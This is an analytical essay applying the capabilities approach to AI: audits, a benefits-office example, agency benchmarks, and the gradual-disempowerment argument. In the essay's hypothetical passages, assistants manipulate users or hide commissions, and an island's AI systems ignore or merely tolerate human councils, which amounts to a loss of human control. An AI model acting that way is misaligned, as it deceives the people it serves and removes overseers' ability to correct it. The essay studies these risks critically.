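Overriding someone's choice is occasionally justified. London and Heidari use an example from the philosopher Alan Goldman, in which a man deep in conversation steps onto a downtown train when he means to go uptown, and his friend pulls him off. This is justified only because four conditions all hold: the friend knows what the man would choose, the man doesn't know a crucial fact, there is no time to tell him, and a tug on the arm is minor compared with taking the wrong train.

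London and Heidari offer the model as a common vocabulary for people who work on ethics and people who build AI. They do not want engineers to program the conditions into a computer and automate the test. The model is useful as a vocabulary, but it does not provide a way to measure r.

### Auditing and designing with the list

Ratti and Graves propose an audit for medical AI that looks for problems in how developers build a system. They use Nussbaum's ten capabilities and argue that items can be added to the list but not removed, because removing any of them would violate human dignity. In the formal model, a longer list adds minimums, which can make Q∗ smaller but never larger. A system that passes today might therefore fail under a longer list, while one that fails today would still fail.

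The auditors ask which conversion factors people need to benefit from the system, and how the developers have taken these into account. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a case where developers had not done this. A program widely used in American health care rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients, because its developers had used past spending on a patient's care as a measure of need. They had in effect assumed that everyone had the same access to care, when spending is lower for patients who have trouble getting it.

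The audit has four steps. The developers write a detailed account of how they built the system. Software then picks out the passages relevant to conversion factors. Auditors trained in ethics or social science study these passages. Finally, the auditors meet the developers to discuss changes to the design.

Ratti and Graves imagine a company that delivers meals to people with diabetes and uses AI to choose the recipients from health records. Its developers may have assumed that everyone has a freezer and a microwave. They may also have left out scanned paper records because these are full of gaps, and so excluded patients from poorer areas. The program will choose badly if it treats all patients with missing blood tests alike, since one may be ignoring her doctor, another may have no transport to the clinic, and another may be testing herself at home.

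This is a proposal illustrated with an invented case. It covers only health and relies on the company's own auditors and documents. Reviewing how a company chose its patients can reveal a bad assumption, but someone still has to check afterwards who ate the meals.

Designers can also use the list from the start. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (Ratti, 2025) distinguishes judging a system's tasks and goals by outside commitments from building such commitments into its components. *Capability-sensitive design*, which the philosopher of technology Ilse Oosterlaken helped develop, builds them in. Since conversion factors affect how much a product does for its user, designers have to consider the user's surroundings along with the product. In *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* (2020), Naomi Jacobs made this a method by combining Nussbaum's list with value sensitive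 design, in which designers study the values of the people a technology will affect while they do the technical work. She illustrates it with a hypothetical therapy chatbot.

London and Heidari add that a technology should not only make up a deficit in some capability but also help people pursue projects they care about. Delivered meals might bring a diabetic man above the minimum for health, but if cooking for friends is one of his great pleasures, a program that helps him plan and shop for healthy meals would serve him better.

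### A benefits office brings in an assistant

All figures in this example are invented. Every year the same 1,000 people claim a benefit that they need for food and rent. Clerks used to take the claims at a counter. The office replaces the counter with an AI assistant that takes claims by chat, decides them, and sends each claimant a letter.

| | Clerks | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Can make a claim | 1,000 | 960 |
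| Get the right decision first time | 800 | 912 |
| Get a wrong decision | 200 | 48 |
| Understand the mistake and get it corrected in time | 120 | 18 |
| Go without the money they are owed | 80 | 70 |

The office can truthfully report that it gets more decisions right and that fewer people go without. But only 10 of the 70 people who now go without were among the 80 who did before. The other 60 used to get their money and no longer do, because they cannot use the chat or cannot understand the letter. The assistant has helped 70 people, but it has brought these 60 below the threshold for bodily health, and the office has emptied Q∗ for each of them.

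The office has acted wrongly under London and Heidari's first condition. An official might reply that going back to the clerks would leave 80 people below the threshold instead of 70. This reply has some merit, because the condition forbids pushing people below the threshold but does not require anyone to lift them above it. Requiring only that may be reasonable for a private company, but a government owes the threshold to everyone, so it also wrongs the people it could have helped and didn't.

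The office can avoid this choice by reopening the counter for the 40 people who can't use the assistant and the 48 who get a wrong decision. Its clerks would then have 88 cases instead of 1,000, and much more time for each. Nussbaum asks governments to look for ways to avoid such choices, as Kerala did with its school meals.

The table also leaves out claimants who were lucky to get a right decision, because they could not have corrected a wrong one. Of the 48 claimants with a wrong decision, 30 could not get it corrected. If the 912 with a right decision are similar, 570 of them could not have done so either. They have their money this year, but they lack the opportunity to correct a mistake, which most claimants had when there were clerks to ask.

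Suppose the auditors add two capabilities to the list. One is control over personal data. The assistant guesses from people's wording whether they are depressed, and the office calls in 150 of them for extra checks without telling them why. The other is epistemic autonomy. The assistant advises 300 claimants on which training course to take, a choice that affects what jobs they can do later, and the ministry has secretly instructed it to favour the cheapest. Fifty people are in both groups, so 400 people are affected (150 + 300 − 50). All 400 receive their money, but counting them raises the number of people below at least one threshold from 70 to 470.

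If the two additions are new items, there are 400 shortfalls under the longer list that did not exist under the old one. If, as seems more likely, they are specifications of practical reason, affiliation and the other existing items, these 400 people were already below a threshold and the auditors missed it. In either case, the additions make auditors look at something besides money, and the office owes these people the same remedies. It should tell people about the guess, let them have their claims decided without it, and publish the instruction about courses.

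A fair audit would also apply the longer list to the clerks. If the ministry had secretly told them to recommend the cheapest course too, the claimants they served already lacked a capability on that list, and the assistant did not cause the loss.

### Scoring assistants on their support for agency

Developers can also test how an AI model behaves before anyone uses it. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models for six kinds of behaviour that they think support human agency, people's capacity to shape their own future through their actions. A language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users for each behaviour. A second model graded every reply out of ten, deducting points for each fault.

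| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | Asks for help but leaves out something crucial | 24.2 |
| Avoiding value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | 42.1 |
| Correcting misinformation | Sends a dense paragraph with one false claim in it | 39.6 |
| Deferring important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2 |
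| Encouraging learning | Asks for guidance without being told the answer | 33.5 |
| Maintaining social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0 |

Most of these have an obvious counterpart on Nussbaum's list. Deferring decisions and respecting unusual values fall under "practical reason"; correcting errors and encouraging learning fall under "senses, imagination and thought"; and social boundaries fall under "affiliation".

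The average is misleading here, as it was in the benefits office. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average across all six behaviours, 54.6 per cent, but the lowest score of all 25 models for avoiding value manipulation, 14.5 per cent. Newer models were not always better. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 per cent for maintaining social boundaries, while the later Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 per cent.

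In a later version of the paper, Sturgeon and colleagues added nine models from 2026 and tested them on a sample of 600 messages. Two Claude models scored just over 70 per cent, and the other seven scored between 31 and 44. The researchers also varied the standing instructions that a company gives a model before people use it. All nine models scored higher when told to support users' autonomy than when told to follow requests directly and efficiently. The difference was largest for deferring important decisions, at 30 points on average. A benefits office could therefore buy a high-scoring model and substantially lower its score with one sentence of instructions, so evaluators need to test the finished service as well as the model.

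The grades depend on contestable judgements, so the researchers checked them by having 468 people rate 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the AI grader's agreement with the average human rating was 0.58, while individual people's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. The grader was thus closer to the typical view than most people were, but there was no strong consensus among people.

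Some of the disagreement is about what agency requires. An assistant that agrees to be somebody's companion loses points on social boundaries, but Edith, who cannot leave her house, chose her companion knowing exactly what it is. People may also have good reasons for handing over a decision. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their choices reflect assumptions about agency, and ask developers not to treat the scores as a target or a ranking.

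### Training a system to help people flourish

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) propose going beyond testing. The group includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that work on making AI safe mostly teaches systems what to avoid, and that developers should also train them to support human flourishing. Developers could train models on more text, from many cultures, that shows people treating one another well. They could also use interactions that last for months, so that the models learn to return to earlier decisions and sometimes resist a passing wish that conflicts with a user's long-term goals. An assistant's memory could give more weight to a user's lasting projects than to her impulses. The paper proposes a research programme and does not describe a system that anyone has trained.

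Flourishing is a riskier target for an AI system than capability because it consists of functionings, such as actually having friends, health and worthwhile pursuits, which Nussbaum leaves to people's own choice. An assistant trained to raise everyone's level of affiliation might keep urging someone who prefers solitude to go out. Laukkonen and colleagues recognize the danger of paternalism and argue that users should decide what the system pursues. Users could choose an assistant that holds them to their goals or one that simply follows instructions.

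Consent helps, but it does not settle how an assistant should guide someone. Suppose a woman says in January that she wants to finish her novel this year, and in June asks for help planning a long holiday. She may be giving in to an impulse, or she may have changed her mind. An assistant that steered her back to the novel by making the holiday sound dull would fail the test of the man on the wrong train, because it has plenty of time to tell her what she may have overlooked. It can mention the novel once and then help with the holiday. Since a chatbot can nearly always tell its user what she is missing, it will rarely be justified in doing more unless she has asked it to. London and Heidari give the example of a person who, before going out drinking, installs software to stop himself sending messages he would regret.

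The list is therefore better suited to training an AI system not to take away people's capabilities. Developers could reward an assistant for leaving people able to think, decide and meet others, but not for getting them to do these things.

### What single conversations leave out

Each test in HumanAgencyBench is one message and one reply. Sturgeon and colleagues expect that longer interactions also affect agency and want future research to study them. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly argue that existing tests of flourishing cannot show whether an assistant helps people grow or makes them dependent on it.

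Replies that each score well can together leave a person less capable. Suppose a woman's assistant sets out the main considerations for every decision she faces and leaves the choice to her. Every reply would score well for leaving important decisions to the user, but after five years she may be unable to think of the considerations herself. Conversely, a reply that picks a man's pension for him would score badly, but if he makes every other decision on his own, he has lost very little.

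Rare failures also matter more over a lifetime. If an assistant gives manipulative advice in only 1 per cent of important conversations, someone who has 200 of them has an 87 per cent chance of receiving such advice at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, if the failures are independent). Whether this harms her depends on things outside the conversation, such as whether she has a sister who will tell her the advice is bad. Because capabilities depend on both the person and her circumstances, the same reply can leave one user's capabilities intact and reduce another's. The test also leaves out people who never use the assistant, including the 40 in the benefits office example who could no longer claim.

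For longer studies, Laukkonen and colleagues suggest measuring whether an assistant helps people finish a task while building the skill to do it alone, or to supervise it as an expert would. This comes close to measuring a capability, because it tests what people could do without the assistant. Since such studies are slow, Laukkonen and colleagues also suggest measuring short-term changes in people's *sense* of autonomy, competence and connection to others as a substitute. That seems less reliable, because users in the study by Sharma and colleagues rated potentially disempowering conversations highly.

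The benefits office could run a better test by introducing the assistant in a randomly chosen half of its branches and following everyone entitled to the benefit, including people who gave up on claiming. It could ask some of them to claim without the assistant and count how many could get a mistake corrected. It would also have to decide how long to wait before measuring the effects. London and Heidari describe a person's freedom only at the time of the interaction, and note that choosing the period is an ethical decision. After three months, the office might find only that claimants had saved time, but after five years it might find that none of its clerks knew the rules well enough to tell when the assistant was wrong.

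## Who can secure capabilities when AI is advanced

When the clerks in a benefits office no longer know the rules, the office depends on whoever runs its AI assistant. If clinics, schools and courts came to depend on AI in the same way, their services might be better than ever, which could make Nussbaum's thresholds easier to reach. But people might also have less power to insist on those services, so the thresholds could be harder to guarantee.

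### Cheaper expertise

Many people fall below a threshold because nobody nearby knows how to help them. In a hypothetical district, 100,000 people need an average of three medical consultations a year, and the government has $600,000 for them. If each consultation requires a doctor and costs $10, the district can provide 60,000 of the 300,000 it needs. If a nurse with an AI system can do the job equally well for $2, the district can provide all 300,000. Teaching and legal advice might become cheaper in the same way. Cheaper expertise could therefore spare poor states from choosing which thresholds to leave unmet.

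But people often lack more than expertise. A nurse may diagnose pneumonia but have no antibiotics. A tenant may learn from a chatbot that her eviction is illegal, but live in a town where court cases take six years.

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) states the hopeful view most fully in its 2025 Human Development Report, *A matter of choice*. The report begins with a slowdown in the Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. A few years ago, the world as a whole was on course to reach the "very high" category by 2030. The trend from 2021 to 2024 would have delayed this by only a few years, but UNDP now projects a delay of decades.

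UNDP recommends that governments build a "complementarity economy", in which AI helps people do their jobs instead of replacing them. It also recommends that they steer innovation toward human development, for example with new benchmarks that measure how much AI contributes to it, and that they invest in education and health care, using AI to adapt lessons to each pupil and to support health workers where expertise is scarce.

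Some evidence suggests that AI most helps people with the least expertise. UNDP cites research in which AI improved the performance of new call-centre workers more than that of experienced ones. If the same is true in medicine, the district's nurses have more to gain from AI than its doctors. UNDP also notes that demand for radiologists is as high as ever, a decade after people began predicting that AI would replace them.

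UNDP surveyed more than 21,000 people in 21 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. About 20 per cent already used AI. In countries below the "very high" category of human development, about two-thirds expected to use it for education, health or work within a year. More people expected AI to augment their work (61 per cent) than to automate it (51 per cent), and many expected both. According to IISD, a research institute that summarised the findings, only 13 per cent thought AI could lead to job losses. These figures show that people are hopeful, but not that AI has raised anyone above a threshold. UNDP conducted most of the survey by telephone, which leaves out people without phones, who may be the furthest below.

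UNDP calls attempts to predict the future self-defeating, but its plan for a complementarity economy depends on a large prediction, that "there will always be spaces, however in flux, where humans shine". The case of the radiologists does not settle whether this is true, because a system that reads scans does only part of their job, and later systems may do more. The recommendations on health and education depend less on the prediction, since a government could use AI to treat and teach people even if it no longer needed them to work, though it might then have less reason to do so.

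### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system rebelling. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A government needs workers to tax, officials to carry out its policies and soldiers to defend it.
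3. Competition pushes firms and governments to replace people with AI wherever it is cheaper or better.
4. As institutions come to need people less, they have less reason to serve them, and people find it harder to control them.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. For example, companies that grow rich from AI can lobby for laws that favour more automation.
6. People may end up unable to influence what happens to them.

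The second step matters most for capabilities. A government that depends on taxes from skilled workers has a selfish reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. If it also relies on human soldiers, it has a reason to avoid provoking citizens, since soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. If machines did the work and the policing, the government would need other reasons to provide clinics and tolerate protests.

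Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people may struggle to get even food and shelter, from relative disempowerment, in which they may be richer than today but have little say in how their society develops. The relative kind is harder to detect. The Human Development Index would go up, because it measures health, education and income but not political power.

Countries that live off natural resources offer a partial precedent. Rulers who get their income from oil depend less on an educated, productive population, so they have less reason to provide schools or allow freedoms. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains that Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect automation to have a similar effect, which they call the "intelligence curse".

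However, some oil states provide generously for their citizens. Kuwaitis pay no personal income tax and get free schooling and health care. In May 2024 the emir suspended Kuwait's parliament for up to four years, and these benefits continued. Kuwait is only one small country, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a government that does not need its citizens' taxes may take away their political power long before it cuts services such as health care.

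### How strong the argument is

Resource wealth does not always have this effect. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) mentions Norway, which invests its oil profits in a fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, so it may matter whether good institutions exist before the money arrives. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, and likewise urges governments to pass such taxes before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. But the Norwegian government still needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so its record does not show how a government would treat citizens it did not need.

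People might also live on what they own, as many retirees do. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) describes a proposal by Le Grand for "universal basic capital", which would give every citizen an equity stake. This seems safer than a yearly payment, because a government would have to confiscate shares to take them away but could let a payment lapse. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution shifts the burden to the state, which then has to keep serving people's interests. Shares depend on the state too, because they are worth something only as long as courts and police protect them. Someone who loses her savings today can usually go back to work, but she couldn't if nobody wanted to hire people.

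A more basic objection is that governments already look after many people whose labour they do not need, such as pensioners and people with severe disabilities. Nussbaum criticises theories that base justice on mutual advantage because they have trouble explaining what we owe to people who cannot contribute economically. On her view, nobody would lose an entitlement by becoming economically useless. Kulveit and colleagues can agree, because their argument concerns why institutions respect people's entitlements, not why people have them. They can also reply that pensioners and disabled people have relatives who work, and that most workers expect to grow old. These ties might protect people less if nobody had economic power. Still, economic usefulness is not the only reason governments look after people.

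Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one treat people as onlookers, including feedback that makes matters worse but leaving out resistance that could slow or reverse the process. Examples of resistance include the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 to demand rules on AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. For example, the European Union may absorb job losses better than the United States because it has stronger social protection.

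Jedlička is convincing about the near future, when employers still need most of their workers. But a strike works because it deprives an employer of labour. The screenwriters had power because the studios could not yet do without them, whereas people with no jobs have no labour to withhold. They could still protest or vote, but it is uncertain how much either would achieve against a government that did not depend on them. This is a reason to seek legal protection early.

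In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson suggests that society could deal with such problems as they emerge, provided that people notice them while they still have enough power to act. He also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. Humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and AI systems that reliably pursued good aims might govern much better. If so, better government might be worth the loss of control.

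### Capabilities that people can count on

To answer Davidson, we need to ask whether people can rely on what they have. Wolff and de-Shalit argue that governments should give people real opportunities for *secure* functionings. Two tenants may live in identical flats, but one is worse off if her landlord can evict her next week.

A *secure capability* is one that does not depend on another party's continued goodwill. This is narrower than Wolff and de-Shalit's idea because it leaves out risks that do not depend on anybody's will, such as drought. A person can have a secure capability without being self-sufficient. A patient depends on her doctor, but she does not rely only on the doctor's goodwill if she can go to another clinic, take a complaint to court or help vote out the health minister.

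Nussbaum describes Vasanti, a poor woman in Ahmedabad, India, who had left an abusive husband. Her brothers lent her money, which let her earn a living, but they could demand it back at any time. She became more secure when she got a loan from a women's organisation instead, because she could keep up the payments as long as she worked. Her security therefore depended partly on her ability to earn, an ability Kulveit and colleagues fear people will lose.

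AI systems run an imaginary island. They grow the food, treat the sick and teach the children, and no one is poor. The residents speak freely and elect a council, but the systems ignore it. The residents are below the threshold for control over their environment because they cannot take part effectively in political choices. They also fall short in practical reason because the systems look after them like infants. Both capabilities are already on her list, so the existing list is enough to explain what is wrong on the island.

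In a second version of the island, the systems carry out every decision the council makes, but only because they choose to. The residents could not switch them off, replace them or grow their own food. As long as the systems cooperate, the residents can do everything on Nussbaum's list. But if the systems have a 2 per cent chance of stopping each year, they have a 64 per cent chance of stopping within 50 years (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

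Davidson could reply that good AI systems might be far more reliable than that. If the yearly chance were 0.01 per cent, the risk over 50 years would be only about half a per cent, and many democracies have been less stable. This is a serious reply, but the islanders would need a way to know that the risk was so low. They would also have no way to recover if they were wrong, whereas voters can usually replace a bad government after a few years.

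If the residents somehow knew that the systems would never change their behaviour, people who care only about outcomes would have no objection left. On Pettit's view of freedom, the residents would still be unfree, because they would live at someone else's discretion. Nussbaum's theory supports a similar conclusion, since she regards capabilities as entitlements, and people have no right to a favour. But if the alternative were a democracy in which many people went hungry, it would be hard to blame anyone for choosing the island.

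Security is a way of having each of the ten capabilities on Nussbaum's list, so it does not need to be added as an eleventh. An evaluator can test for it by asking what people could still do if their provider wanted to stop. In London and Heidari's model, this means checking that everyone's real freedom, Q∗, would still contain at least one option. To be more secure, the islanders could keep some farms and clinics that humans know how to run, but they would then have fewer resources for other things. The trade-off is easier to justify for food and medicine than for entertainment.

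### Who should bear the duty

Nussbaum gives governments the main duty to secure capabilities. AI could make governments more dependent on the firms that supply it, so it is worth comparing what governments and firms can deliver and how people could hold each to its duty.

| Who | What they can deliver | What people can do if they fail | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Laws, taxes and services for everyone in the country | Vote, protest or go to court | May be poor, or come to need their citizens less |
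| Firms | Cheap expertise, quickly and across borders | Switch supplier, sue or complain to a regulator | Can raise prices or withdraw |
| International bodies | Common standards, research and some money | Press their own government to act | Can rarely compel anyone |
| AI systems | Advice and services at any hour | Appeal to the people who control them, if anyone does | Cannot yet answer for their failures |

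In the district with the nurses, the government owes people health care but may have to rent the AI system from a foreign company. If the price of a consultation doubled to $4, the same budget would pay for only half the consultations people need. UNDP points out that some of the computing power, data and talent behind AI is highly concentrated, and that few people have much direct say over it. A right of access to AI would not end the government's dependence on a supplier, because it would still have to buy access from someone. The government could protect itself by signing a long-term contract, getting a model it can run on its own computers, and training nurses well enough to work without AI.

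Firms should at least not push anyone below a threshold, and should give notice before withdrawing a service that people rely on. They are ill suited to a general duty to secure capabilities because they answer mainly to owners and paying customers, who rarely include the people furthest below the thresholds. International bodies could help poor states bargain with these firms. Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccination in poor countries, already pools these countries' demand for vaccines, and a similar body could buy access to AI for many health ministries at once.

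An AI system can be good at securing capabilities, especially if its developers train it to support human flourishing, but anyone with a duty must also answer to the people they fail. Nobody can vote out an AI system or sue it for damages. AI would be more useful in helping people enforce their claims against those who do have duties. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that represent people's interests. For example, a landlord or a housing office would find it harder to ignore a tenant who has cheap legal help from AI.

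States therefore still seem the best place for the main duty, because they can act for everyone and people have established ways to challenge them. But "the state" consists of many institutions, and they need different tasks. Allen, Hubbard and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, set out six tasks and propose dividing responsibility among public institutions and democratic mechanisms:

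- reducing harm from the production and use of technology;
- blocking bad actors;
- detecting new abilities in AI systems and keeping humans in control of them;
- finding opportunities and steering technology toward public goods;
- developing people's skills;
- strengthening democracy's capacity to steer.

Their approach rests on political philosopher Danielle Allen's power-sharing liberalism. It holds that a just society needs political equality and inclusive institutions, which depend on the material and social conditions for flourishing. This resembles Siddle's proposal to make participation the foundation of the other capabilities. It also explains why the second version of the island, where residents have plenty of everything except power, would be unsatisfactory.

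Allen and colleagues also distinguish between risks from what an AI system does and risks from how it interacts with society. If a program that advises judges on bail learned from racially biased data, its advice may repeat the bias, which is a fault in the program. But even if the program were unbiased, judges might leave more and more decisions to it, until the public no longer saw the court as legitimate. Kulveit and colleagues describe this sort of gradual loss. An audit of the program would not find it, so someone has to be responsible for watching the court as well as the software.

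Allen and colleagues write mainly about the United States, though they think other countries could adapt their framework. The framework relies on working democratic institutions, so it offers the least to people whose governments can already ignore them. An AI model they can run themselves, or help from abroad, may do more for those people than a better division of tasks at home.

### Protections in force in 2026

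Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban protects epistemic autonomy because it applies to how a system influences someone's judgement, regardless of whether she ends up with true beliefs. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so users do not have to rely on a company's good intentions.

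The ban might cover the assistant that recommended three care homes without mentioning its commissions, but only if the deception was likely to cause the woman or her father significant harm. If the home she chose was just overpriced, she might have no protection. She would also have to suspect something before she could complain. A duty to disclose commissions would protect her judgement better than a ban on serious manipulation alone.

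Brussels and Geneva both have rules that protect people's capability to deal with the state without a computer. The Brussels rule is more concrete, but the regional parliament could repeal it by an ordinary vote. Geneva's right is part of the cantonal constitution, so only another popular vote can remove it.
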